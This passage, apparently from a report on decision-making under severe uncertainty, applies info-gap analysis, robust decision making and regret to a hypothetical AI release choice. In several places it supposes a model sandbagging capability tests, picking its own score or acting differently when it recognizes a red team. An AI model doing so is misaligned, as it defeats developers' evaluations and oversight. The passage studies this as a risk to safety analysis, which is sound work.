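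Withholding causes no harm, so its robustness is unlimited and it would always rank first if the only requirement were a limit on harm. The developer has to add a requirement about benefit, which the method permits. Requiring at least 1 unit of benefit eliminates withholding and leaves vetted release as the most robust option, but requiring at least 5 eliminates vetted release too. The developer's choice of requirements therefore influences the result much as probabilities do in an expected-value calculation, and a critic can dispute it just as easily.

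### A tested safeguard and a new one

Suppose next that the developer wants open release, concedes that *c* is 0.2, and has to choose between two safeguards. The harm is 100 × 0.2 × *m*, or 20*m*. The developer has used one safeguard for years and estimates that it misses 5% of attempts. The other is new, and the few early tests suggest that it misses only 1%. The analyst decides that errors in the new safeguard's miss rate could be twice as large, and lets the rates rise to 0.05 + 0.05α for the tested safeguard and 0.01 + 0.1α for the new one. The worst-case harm is then 1 + α with the tested safeguard and 0.2 + 2α with the new one.

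| Tolerated harm (units) | Robustness of the tested safeguard | Robustness of the new safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fails at its estimate | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.4 |

The new safeguard is more robust when the tolerated harm is below 1.8 units, and the tested one is more robust above that. Ben-Haim calls this preference reversal. A stricter developer should therefore choose the less familiar safeguard. If the tested one is expected to use up the whole limit, its reliability doesn't help, and the developer has to hope that the new one is nearly as good as it looks. A developer with a laxer limit can tolerate the tested safeguard's higher miss rate and is better off avoiding surprises.

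Ben-Haim calls the general problem an innovation dilemma, in which one option looks better but is much less certain. His examples include new vaccination programs and genetically engineered seeds. The right choice depends on whether the familiar option would meet the need, so neither "always try to improve" nor "if it works, leave it alone" is right in every case.

Ben-Haim (2010) cites "proxy theorems" showing that, under particular conditions, the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. In the safeguards example, one such condition is that the tested safeguard's error, measured in units of 0.05, has the same probability distribution as the new safeguard's error, measured in units of 0.1. The distribution can take any form. The probability that a safeguard keeps harm within the limit is then the probability that its scaled error is no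 larger than its robustness, so the more robust safeguard is at least as likely to keep harm within the limit. This conclusion no longer follows if the analyst has misjudged how much less certain the new safeguard is.

Ben-Haim also cites evidence that foraging animals and financial investors behave like info-gap analysts in settings where competition eliminates those who bet badly. This is weak support for using the method on an AI release, because foragers and investors make the same kind of bet many times and see the results, whereas a developer may be making a particular bet for the first time.

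### Is it maximin?

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has campaigned since 2006 against the spread of info-gap theory in Australia, where ecologists had adopted it. Ben-Haim had described the theory as radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), Sniedovich proved that info-gap theory is a special case of maximin, the worst-case rule that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s.

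The proof turns the analysis into a game against nature. A player chooses an option and a horizon α, and nature then picks the worst values in the set of size α. The player receives α if the option still meets the requirement and nothing otherwise. A player who follows maximin will name the largest α at which some option is sure to meet the requirement and choose that option, just as an info-gap analyst does. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, also identified robustness with an established measure called the radius of stability, which is how far a system can move from a given point, in the worst direction, before it becomes unstable.

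Ben-Haim had argued that info-gap cannot be a worst-case method because its sets grow without limit, so for every bad event there is a worse one further out. Sniedovich replies in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* that when the question is whether an option meets a requirement, it either does or doesn't, so the worst case is that it fails.

Ben-Haim gives a better reply in the 2010 answers, arguing that people who use the two rules can make different choices from the same information. In the safeguard example, suppose the developer believes α is 1 and tolerates 1 unit of harm. At α = 1, the worst case is 2 units with the tested safeguard and 2.2 with the new one, so someone applying maximin directly to harm picks the tested one, even though both figures exceed the limit. An info-gap analyst picks the new safeguard because it stays within the limit up to α = 0.4,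 while the tested one exceeds it at any α above 0. Ben-Haim concedes that an observer could always describe the info-gap choice as maximin by attributing a suitable horizon to the chooser, but replies that choosers are not free to adjust their own beliefs about the horizon to get an acceptable answer.

Sniedovich's proof is correct, and it shows that info-gap is not radically new. But Ben-Haim is right that the two rules need different inputs. Maximin applied directly to harm needs a limit on how bad the harm can get, which the developer may not have, while info-gap needs a limit on how much harm the developer will accept.

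In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2012), Matthias Troffaes and John Paul Gosling compared info-gap with a rule called Γ-minimax and worked out when the two lead to the same choice. They discussed their work with both Ben-Haim and Sniedovich. A user of Γ-minimax starts from a set of probability distributions, finds the highest expected loss each option could have under any of them, and chooses the option for which this is lowest. (The version for rewards is Γ-maximin.) If the set contains every distribution over the values in U(α), the rule amounts to comparing worst cases at horizon α.

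Let L\*(α) be the lowest worst-case loss that any option offers at horizon α. Troffaes and Gosling proved that info-gap and Γ-minimax select the same options if

1. L\*(α) equals the loss that the info-gap analyst tolerates, and
2. L\* starts to rise immediately beyond α (its slope to the right is positive).

This explains the disagreement over the safeguards. A tolerated harm of 1 unit matches a horizon of 0.4, at which the new safeguard has the lower worst-case harm (1 unit against 1.4). The example in Ben-Haim's style used a horizon of 1, which matches a tolerated harm of 2 units. At that tolerance, the tested safeguard is slightly more robust (1 against 0.9), and both rules would choose it.

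They also gave examples in which each condition fails. In one, the first option causes no loss up to a horizon of 1 and the second causes none up to 2. Γ-minimax at a horizon of 1 treats them as equal, while info-gap sensibly favors the second. In the other example, the losses from two options both jump past the tolerated level at the same horizon. Info-gap rates the options equally, even though one has a lower worst-case loss at every horizon, while Γ-minimax sensibly favors the option with the lower loss.

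One application of info-gap was deciding how many animals to test in an imported herd of 250, where a missed infection costs 10 million units. If customs officials tolerate an expected cost of 3 million, the most robust plan is to test 10 animals, which keeps the expected cost within that limit for any infection probability up to about 0.0015 per animal. No other plan is better than testing 10 animals under every distribution confined to that range. But the same is true of testing any number from 1 to 10, so the info-gap choice in this example was the most cautious of the plans that a reasonable official could defend.

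### Outside the horizon

Sniedovich's more serious criticism is that info-gap analysts apply maximin only near an estimate that, by their own account, may be badly wrong. He does not object to maximin itself, which engineers and economists use widely. The nearest value at which an option fails determines its robustness, so the result would be the same if the range of possible values were a thousand times as large. Two options can therefore have equal robustness even if one works almost everywhere outside the horizon and the other almost nowhere.

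Sniedovich compares this to a treasure hunt in which someone guesses that the treasure is in downtown Melbourne and searches only near there, though it may be in the Simpson Desert. The 2007 paper gives a numerical example with two investments and a required return of 10. If the investor estimates returns of 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% of the money in the first investment. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust plan is an even split, with almost twice the robustness. An investor who is only guessing has no reason to prefer either pair of estimates, or the plan that follows from it.

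Ben-Haim calls Sniedovich's treatment "tendentious" and replies that an info-gap analyst never assumes the estimate is correct. The sets of possible values around the estimate keep expanding until the option fails. The analyst can be confident only near the estimate if the robustness is small, but over a wide range if it is large.

In the release example, the objection turns out to be correct. A model that sandbags completely, so that *c* is really 1, is 50 times as capable as the estimate, which puts it at α = 49. Both horizons end long before that, at 2.2 and 13.1. Yet if *m* stays at 0.05, vetted release causes only 0.25 units of harm and is still acceptable. The robustness value cannot reveal this because the sets let both numbers rise together, and vetted release first fails at the corner where *c* is about 0.28 and *m* about 0.71. Of all the combinations above the two estimates at which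 vetted release stays within the limit, the set at α = 13.1 covers only about 38% by area. (Area is not probability, so this says nothing about how likely the rest are.)

Here the robustness value makes vetted release look worse than it is, but it can also be too reassuring. With *c* at 1, vetted release fails if the safeguards miss 25% of attempts, which is only five times the estimate. A developer who reads 13.1 as a fourteenfold margin on each number overlooks that one may be wrong by far more than the other.

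Sandbagging causes a further problem when errors are measured as fractions of the estimate. If the model had held back more in the tests, and the developer had estimated *c* at 0.002 instead of 0.02, the predicted harm of open release would be 0.01 units and its robustness would be √100 − 1 = 9. The model would be just as dangerous, but open release would look much more robust. When errors are unintentional, a low score is some evidence of low capability. If the model may have chosen the score, Ben-Haim's reply that the sets keep expanding helps little, because the model would also have set where they start and how quickly they grow.

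### How errors are scaled

Letting *c* and *m* rise by the same fraction treats a doubling of one as comparable to a doubling of the other. Suppose the developer has tested the safeguards much more thoroughly and lets *m* rise only a quarter as fast, so that *m* = 0.05(1 + α/4). The robustness of open release then rises from 2.2 to exactly 4, and that of vetted release from 13.1 to about 25.8. If the developer returns to equal fractions but also allows the number of serious attempts to exceed its estimate by the fraction α, the values fall to about 1.2 and 4.8. The robustness values therefore depend on which estimates are allowed to err and by how much, even when the model and the safeguards stay the same.

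Vetted release is always preferable to open release because it causes a twentieth of the harm at every value of *c* and *m*. The choice between safeguards is less secure. With a tolerated harm of 1.5 units, the new safeguard has a robustness of 0.65, against 0.5 for the tested one, but this assumes that errors in its miss rate could be twice as large as those in the tested safeguard's. If they could be five times as large, the new safeguard's worst-case harm is 0.2 + 5α and its robustness falls to 0.26, so the tested safeguard is more robust. If they could be no larger, the new safeguard is more robust at any limit and there is no preference reversal. The analyst therefore needs to judge how plausible different errors are, although info-gap was supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

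The ecological statistician Keith Hayes made this point in a 2011 report for an Australian risk research center. Sniedovich's *Second Call for The Reassessment* (2011) quotes Hayes's warning that analysts who chose info-gap to avoid specifying a probability distribution "may be disappointed". *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviews the method's use in ecology and lists four concerns: arbitrary scaling, sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local character of the analysis, and the way users bring in ideas of plausibility as they go along. The review also found that ecologists had applied info-gap almost entirely to errors in the numbers that go into a model, and had mostly ignored errors in the model's structure and dependence between its parameters.

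The release example has the same weakness, since enlarging the sets for *c* and *m* never allows for an attack that does more than 1 unit of harm. Dependence between *c* and *m* is less of a problem for the worst case, since the sets already include the combination in which both are high. It matters more when the analyst decides how large to make the sets, because a reason to expect a large error in *c* may also be a reason to expect one in *m*.

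### When the estimate deserves trust

Sniedovich allows that data, experience and familiarity with a problem can sometimes justify an estimate, but adds that the problem is then not one of severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim says that people who understand a system well can use probabilities and do not need info-gap. This leaves a more modest use for the method, in cases where a developer has good grounds for thinking that an estimate is roughly right but cannot say how likely an error of a given size is or how large the error could be.

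Suppose the developer estimates *m* from thousands of red-team attempts to get past the safeguards, and from later observations of real attempts on an earlier model with the same safeguards. Attackers will differ from the red team, so the true rate could easily be two or three times the estimate, but the developer has reason to doubt that it is 15 times as high. A robustness of 2.2 is then uncomfortably close to errors that might really happen, while 13.1 is far beyond them. Ben-Haim accepts that deciding how much robustness is enough is a value judgment.

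An estimate of *c* deserves less trust if the model may have been sandbagging. For badly uncertain problems, Sniedovich advises repeating the analysis from other starting points, and the critic's figure of *c* = 1 is an obvious one to try. If only *m* can exceed its estimate, by a fraction α, open release fails at once. The harm from vetted release is 0.25(1 + α), so its robustness is 3. This matches the fourfold break-even margin on *m*, because the two methods are the same calculation when only one number is uncertain.

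Hayes and colleagues asked future users of info-gap to give logical arguments for why it should work in their own situation (reprinted in Sniedovich's *Third and Final Call for The Reassessment of the Use and Promotion*, 2013). For vetted release with *c* at 1, the developer would have to argue that the evidence about the safeguards is still reliable if the model is as capable as the critic fears. If the red team got its 5% figure with help from the same model, or if the model behaved differently when it recognized the red team, then *m* needs a new starting point as well.

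## Robust decision making

Users of robust decision making (RDM) try a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. A future is one complete set of values for everything uncertain, which in the release example means a value for *c* and a value for *m*. Unlike info-gap analysts, who start from an estimate and work outward until a plan fails, RDM users don't need an estimate that everyone trusts. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, Steven Bankes and other RAND researchers developed RDM for problems such as climate policy and water supply, where people often can't agree on probabilities.

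*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making (RDM) as running the analysis backward. Policy analysts usually make a prediction and then recommend whatever does best if it comes true. People may then argue about the prediction instead of the plan, or accept a wrong prediction and choose a plan that may fail. RDM analysts start with a plan that someone already favors and work out what would have to be true for another plan to be better. Kahn and Mann did the same with break-even values, but RDM analysts use a computer to vary all the disputed quantities at once.

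### Four futures for the release decision

At the start of an RDM study, the people who have a say in the decision work with analysts to list the uncertainties, the options, the relationships that connect options to outcomes, and the measures for judging those outcomes. In the release example, the uncertainties are *c* and *m*, the options are open release, vetted release and withholding, and the relationship is the harm formula. The developer could use two measures, the limit of 1 unit of harm and the value of each option (its benefit minus its harm).

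The analysts then calculate how each option does in each future. Real studies use many more futures, but four are enough to show the method. Let *c* be either 0.02 or 1, and *m* either 0.05 or 0.5. The table gives each option's value, with its regret in parentheses. Regret is the gap between an option's result in a future and the best result available in that future.

| Future | Open release | Vetted release | Withholding |
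|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.02, *m* = 0.05 | 9.9 (0) | 4.0 (5.9) | 0 (9.9) |
| *c* = 0.02, *m* = 0.5 | 9.0 (0) | 3.95 (5.05) | 0 (9.0) |
| *c* = 1, *m* = 0.05 | 5.0 (0) | 3.75 (1.25) | 0 (5.0) |
| *c* = 1, *m* = 0.5 | −40 (41.5) | 1.5 (0) | 0 (1.5) |
| Largest regret | 41.5 | 5.9 | 9.9 |

Open release is the best option in three futures but disastrous in the fourth. A developer who wants to minimize its largest possible regret would choose vetted release. If the tests turned out to be right, the developer would regret withholding because it would have given up 9.9 units of value.

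An option with low regret can still exceed the harm limit. In the last future, vetted release has no regret because neither alternative does better, but it causes 2.5 units of harm. Its 4 units of benefit outweigh that harm when the developer calculates value, but the harm limit applies regardless of benefit. The developer therefore has to check both measures and decide what to do if they favor different options.

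### Scenario discovery

Anyone can see when open release goes wrong if there are only four futures to compare, but analysts need a statistical search when there are thousands of futures and a dozen uncertain quantities. This search, called scenario discovery, looks for simple conditions that describe most of the failures. Analysts most often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM) for it.

*Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) explains PRIM with a set of 110 model runs, 30 of which are of interest (in RDM, these are usually the failures). The runs differ in their category (a, b or c) and in a number between 0 and 2. PRIM starts with a box that contains all 110 runs. It can shrink the box by removing one category or a thin slice from the top or bottom of the numerical range. The simplest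 version makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box, then repeats this with the smaller box.

The simplest version of PRIM is biased towards large cuts. In the example, it removes a whole category and loses 5 of the 30 failures. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen also tested a gentler rule, which divides the improvement by the number of runs removed. With that rule, PRIM removes a thin slice of the numerical range instead.

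As the box shrinks, its density (the share of runs in the box that are failures) tends to rise, but its coverage (the share of all failures that are in the box) falls. The analyst picks a box from the sequence with reasonably high density and coverage, and few enough conditions for people to understand.

In the release example, the harm limit caps *c* × *m* at 0.01 for open release and 0.2 for vetted release, so each failure region has a curved boundary that no box can match exactly. Suppose the analyst spreads the futures evenly over values of *c* and *m* from 0 to 1 and looks for a box that describes the failures of vetted release.

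| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| *c* and *m* both above 0.2 | 100% | 75% |
| *c* and *m* both above 0.3 | 92% | 90% |
| *c* and *m* both above 0.45 | 63% | 100% |

The middle box leaves out the future in which *c* is 1 and *m* is 0.25. Vetted release causes 1.25 units of harm there, and a critic who believes the AI model is very capable would care about that kind of future. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen acknowledge that boxes aren't always the best description, and that analysts can sometimes improve them by rotating the axes first. Here, taking logarithms of *c* and *m* turns the curve into a straight diagonal line, which a rotated box can follow. Because there are only two numbers and the formula is known, the developer can state the condition on *c* × *m* directly. PRIM is useful when the model of harm is too complicated for that.

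### A water plan in Southern California

In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues report that two years later, RAND analysts modeled the region's water system and tested the plan in 200 simulated futures. These differed in the climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology, and the agency's success in meeting its targets.

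The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. The analysts considered six uncertain quantities and found that high costs came from three conditions occurring together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount of water seeping into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imports more than expected. If any one of these does not happen, the plan should do fairly well.

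The analysts then tried other plans. In one, the agency would begin with the same investments but compare projected supply with demand every five years, and act if the gap passed a preset threshold. That change alone cut the failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also called for early expansion of recycling and of storage of surplus water for dry years. This version failed in 25 futures. Making every early improvement on the list would have removed almost all the failures but been harder to carry out. The analysts couldn't estimate how much harder, because they lacked good cost data and could only rank the plans by difficulty.

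Lempert and colleagues say the analysis helped build support for the plan, even among people who doubted climate change. They are describing their own project, but the claim is believable, because a skeptic can agree that the agency should check every five years and have a response ready without agreeing that there will be less rain.

### Plans that change when warning signs appear

RAND analysts were building such checks into plans before they developed RDM. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) lists Assumption-Based Planning as one of the approaches that RDM combines. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe in *Assumption-Based Planning* how they developed the method for the US Army, whose planners had tried to see as far as 30 years ahead by extrapolating trends. The collapse of the Soviet empire then made even the army's short-term plans uncertain.

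Planners who use the method start by writing down the assumptions behind an existing plan, including unstated ones. An assumption is important if the organization would have to change the plan significantly if it proved false. For each important assumption, the planners look for plausible events that could make it false during the period the plan covers. They then define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption becoming more or less secure. They also plan shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold (or to fail, if failure would be welcome), and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case it fails anyway.

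For vetted release with *c* at 1, the important assumption is that, on average, at most one serious attempt a year gets through. A confirmed breach could be a signpost. Improving the safeguards would be a shaping action, and rehearsing how to shut off access within hours would be a hedging action.

Dewar and colleagues say a signpost should be unambiguous and not the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead. If a critic suspects sandbagging, the developer can't use the model's low score on a capability test as evidence of safety.

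A reliable signpost could greatly reduce regret. Suppose the developer begins with vetted release and learns for certain after three months whether *c* is 0.02 or 1. It then opens access if *c* is 0.02 and continues vetting otherwise. Across the four futures, this plan's largest regret over the year is about 1.5, compared with 5.9 for vetting all year. The regret in that worst case comes entirely from the benefit lost during the first three months.

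Three months of vetted release would provide very little information, because at five serious attempts a year, the developer can expect only one or two in that time. Suppose the developer watches for successful attacks, *c* is really 1, and *m* is 0.5. The expected number of successful attacks in three months is 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. If attacks arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.625), or about 54%. More often than not, the developer would conclude that the model was safe and release it openly, which would cause 37.5 units of harm in the remaining nine months.

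The water agency has an easier task because it can compare supply with demand well before it runs out of water. The developer needs a similar early indicator. It could keep a red team attacking the safeguards throughout the year and track how many attempts get through. That would help estimate *m* without waiting for real attacks, but it wouldn't help estimate *c*.

### How the futures are drawn

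The water plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures, but that share depends on which futures the analysts ran, so it does not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing. RDM analysts commonly choose a range for each uncertain quantity and spread the futures evenly across it, without judging which are more likely. Practitioners call this approach scenario-neutral, but the results in the release example are not neutral.

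An analyst who knows only that *c* and *m* lie between 0 and 1 might draw them evenly from that range. Another, unsure of their order of magnitude, might draw them evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many values fall between 0.01 and 0.1 as between 0.1 and 1. Both choices are reasonable, and neither analyst claims to know any probabilities.

| How the analyst draws *c* and *m* | Open release breaks the limit | Vetted release breaks the limit | Open release has the highest value |
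|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, 0 to 1 | 94% | 48% | 24% |
| Evenly, 0 to 0.5 | 83% | 2% | 60% |
| Logarithmic scale, 0.01 to 1 | 50% | 6% | 82% |
| Logarithmic scale, 0.001 to 1 | 22% | 3% | 92% |

Vetted release breaks the limit in 48% of futures under the first analyst's method and in 6% under the second's. The first analyst draws *c* evenly from 0 to 1, so 98% of the futures have a *c* above the developer's estimate of 0.02. This in effect assumes that the tests were badly wrong. The second analyst uses a logarithmic scale and must choose a lowest value above zero. The lower that value is, the safer every option looks.

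These percentages also assume that *c* and *m* vary independently. If they were always equal, the share of failures for vetted release on the logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 would be 17% instead of 6%.

*Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* tested for the same problem in the Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of rights-holders compete for limited water. The study drew futures in four ways: around recent conditions, from climate projections, from reconstructions of the distant past, and across a range wide enough to include all of these. The four sets led to different conclusions about which uncertainties mattered most and which users were most robust to water shortages.

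In *Impact of scenario selection on robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) found a more reassuring result on a standard lake-pollution test problem. The choice of futures greatly changed how robust each option appeared but had little effect on how the options ranked. The release example partly fits this result. Vetted release breaks the limit less often than open release under every way of drawing futures in the table. But if the developer prefers the option that most often has the highest value, the ranking depends on how the futures are drawn. Vetted release wins in most futures with even draws from 0 to 1, and open release wins by a large margin on either logarithmic scale.

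Practitioners can reasonably reply that an RDM study need not end with a percentage, since its main product is a description of the conditions under which a plan fails. Vetted release breaks the limit when *c* × *m* exceeds 0.2, however many futures the analyst runs in that region, and critics can judge whether such values are plausible. The reply is weaker when the analyst reports a box instead of the exact condition, because a box's coverage and density depend on the sample. The box with *c* and *m* both above 0.3 has 92% coverage and 90% density when values are drawn evenly from 0 to 1, but 87% and 78% when they are drawn evenly on the logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1.

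Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, accepts that there is no strictly neutral way to explore a complex problem, and argues that analysts who vary their assumptions about the world should also vary how they sample futures. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* shows how to check whether robustness changes under many uneven distributions. This brings probabilities back into the analysis, but the parties need not agree on them if an option does well under all the distributions they consider reasonable. Neither open nor vetted release passes this test when the measure is how often each has the highest value, so the developer would have to defend its distribution or use another measure.

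### Missing futures and wrong models

The choice of futures can affect which option wins even if nobody counts how many futures end in failure. In the table of four futures, vetted release has the smallest maximum regret partly because the high value of the miss rate *m* is 0.5. If it were 0.1, the maximum regret from open release would be only 3.5, and open release would win. The result changes at a miss rate of about 0.125, so a developer that wanted to release openly could justify it by calling any higher rate implausible.

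The US Congress faced a similar choice in 2007, when it debated whether to continue a terrorism insurance program. Under the program, created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government had agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that continuing it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would otherwise pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack.

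Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND analysts ran a model thousands of times, varying the share of uninsured losses that Congress would compensate from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other quantities. Only the amount Congress would pay and the likelihood of an attack with more than $40 billion in losses mattered much. The program saved taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed it. In RAND's view, two agencies had reached the wrong answer because they assumed a fixed value for a quantity they could not predict.

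Running more futures doesn't help if the model leaves out something important. The RAND analysts could vary the compensation because they had thought of it. The release formula assumes that each successful attack causes 1 unit of harm. If each caused 10, vetted release would break the limit whenever *c* × *m* exceeded 0.02, and it would fail with *c* at 1 even if the safeguards worked as well as the developer estimated. The developer could discover this by making the harm per successful attack a third uncertain quantity, but somebody would first have to question the formula's assumption.

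Lempert and colleagues use a model to explore the consequences of different assumptions, rather than treating it as an accurate picture of reality. This use is more modest, but the analyst still relies on the model to derive the right consequences from the assumptions. Reed says that analysts often tacitly assume their models are credible and relevant, which he calls a large assumption for river systems whose natural processes and institutions change together. Attackers and safeguards also respond to each other, and researchers have much less experience modeling them than modeling rivers.

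Another limitation is the amount of computation required. With 17 uncertain quantities and ten possible values for each, there are 10^17 combinations, so analysts can run only a tiny sample. A comparison of methods in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists the effort of exploring many futures as a criticism of RDM, and the fact that users need no input probabilities as an advantage. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) notes that PRIM may also give poor results when there are many inputs and each run takes a lot of computation. Arzamasov trains a fast statistical model on a limited number of runs and uses it to predict the results of many more, which PRIM then searches. This reduced the number of runs needed by 75% on average.

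For an AI release, the developer would probably need much less effort to run the computations than to build a model of attackers, users and safeguards that its critics would accept. Anyone can run the invented formula millions of times on a laptop.

### Use in AI policy

By late 2026, researchers had made little use of RDM for AI policy. No one appears to have published a full RDM analysis of an AI release decision, with a simulation model and a systematic search for the conditions under which the decision would fail.

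The closest example is a pilot study, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), which applies the principles of robust decision making to the question of which abilities a government should have ready for an AI emergency. It covers four classes of threat: misuse in biology, misuse in cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each class, the researchers describe scenarios by three yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for one scenario for each of the eight combinations. They then rate by hand whether each government ability would apply in each scenario, whether the government could use it in time, and how much it would help.

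The researchers have rated only 13 of 65 abilities so far, each at most twice. Two abilities, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. If this result holds up, a government could start building both abilities before deciding how cautious to be. But when the researchers counted only abilities that would decisively stop a crisis, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a model's deployment. They say the particular ranking is tentative.

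The pilot also has a version of the sampling problem. Mengesha and colleagues give their scenarios equal weight, but when more than one fitted the same combination, they chose the more severe, so their percentages describe a deliberately severe set of scenarios. They note that the choice of scenarios can distort a plan, as when 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American national planning exercise were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of abilities. Choosing the three characteristics in advance makes such biases easier to see but can't eliminate them.

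In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to treat forecasts of advanced AI as scenarios to prepare for, and to set concrete triggers for revising their plans. They suggest reassessing any plan that assumes slow progress if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects by themselves, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. These triggers work like Dewar and colleagues' signposts, but the researchers did not derive their recommendations by running strategies through thousands of simulated futures.

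Several AI developers already use a kind of signpost, in published policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous capability. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says these policies have clear internal triggers but objects that each one covers a single type of hazard. They have no trigger, for example, for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in various scenarios. The proposal draws on RDM, but Mengesha does not carry out an RDM analysis. The existing triggers are also hard for outsiders to check. According to Mengesha and colleagues, developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed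 one.

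## The three methods applied to one release decision

The developer has now applied a fortiori and break-even arguments, info-gap analysis, and robust decision making (RDM) to the same three options. Each method answers a different question. In the table, *c* is again the chance that an attempt helped by the model succeeds, *m* is the share of attempts that the safeguards miss, and the limit is 1 unit of harm a year.

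| Question | Method | Open release | Vetted release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stay within the limit if *c* is 1? | A fortiori | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it stay within the limit if *m* is 1? | A fortiori | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it stay within the limit if both are 1? | A fortiori | No | No | Yes |
| How high can *c* be, with *m* at its estimate? | Break-even | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
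| By what fraction can *c* and *m* both exceed their estimates? | Info-gap | 2.2 | 13.1 | Unlimited |
| When does it break the limit? | RDM | *c* × *m* above 0.01 | *c* × *m* above 0.2 | Never |
| What is its largest regret in the four futures? | RDM | 41.5 | 5.9 | 9.9 |

In every row except the last, withholding does at least as well as vetted release, and vetted release does at least as well as open release. Any reasonable way of scoring harm would give this order, because vetted release causes a twentieth of the harm of open release at every value of *c* and *m*, and withholding causes none. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that an option that beats another in every scenario ranks higher on any measure of robustness. The developer therefore can't present the first six rows to a critic as six independent confirmations. The last row is different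 because regret takes benefit into account.

### Counting only harm

Withholding meets any limit on harm, even zero, whatever is conceded about *c* or *m*. A developer that ranked its options only by how robustly they limit harm would therefore never release anything, and could decide this without running any tests.

Statisticians know this problem from medical trials. Suppose a planner must choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that might be better or worse, and must decide in advance how to respond to each possible trial result. Under maximin, the planner judges each plan by its worst case, which here is that the new treatment is worse. Any plan that sometimes adopts it would then do some harm, so the best plan under maximin is never to adopt it, whatever the trial shows. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that maximin typically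 leads to such "no-data rules", and traces this criticism of maximin to Leonard Savage in 1951. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), Manski contrasts maximin with minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. In common trials with equal-sized groups, minimax regret is close to picking whichever treatment did better in the trial.

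A milder fix still focuses on worst cases. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) considers scoring each plan by a quantile of its results, such as the median, instead of the average. A plan that wrongly adopts the new treatment 5% of the time has the same median result as one that never does, so the planner can respond to the data without getting a worse score. However, the planner then ignores any error that is rare enough, which is a drawback for an AI release, where the rare error may be the one people fear most.

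### Counting what withholding costs

The simplest addition is a minimum required benefit, which eliminates withholding. Vetted release is then the most robust option, but it provides only 4 units of benefit, so it meets a requirement of 4 but not one of 4.1. If the requirement is 4.1, open release is the only option left and is chosen despite its low robustness. Whoever sets the requirement is judging how much good a model has to do to be worth releasing, and a tiny change in that judgment can switch the choice from vetted to open release.

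Regret has no such sharp cutoff, but it requires an exchange rate between benefit and harm. The regrets in the table count a unit of harm as equal to a unit of benefit, but if a unit of harm is a successful attack, many people would want it to count for much more. In the four futures, vetted release has the smallest maximum regret as long as a unit of harm counts for between about 0.25 and 5.4 units of benefit. Open release does best below that range, and withholding does best above it. A critic and a developer who agree on every fact about the model could therefore still disagree about releasing it, because they weigh harm differently.

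It is not obvious who should set this rate. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that the economist Paul Samuelson made society, rather than economists, responsible for the values in such calculations. In practice, Manski says, researchers often choose them based on some mix of guesses about society's values, studies of people's preferences, and mathematical convenience.

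Regret also depends on which options are listed. Suppose a unit of harm outweighs 5 units of benefit. With all three options, the largest regret is 240 for open release, 9.5 for withholding and 8.5 for vetted release, so vetted release narrowly wins. If the developer drops open release, which nobody was going to choose anyway, the largest regret from withholding falls to about 4, because withholding is no longer compared with the 9.5 units of value that open release would have brought if the tests were right. Vetted release stays at 8.5, so withholding wins. A developer could exploit this by listing a reckless option that it has no intention of taking. Manski doesn't consider such a reversal a sound reason to reject minimax regret, but it is at least a reason to leave options that nobody would defend out of a safety case.

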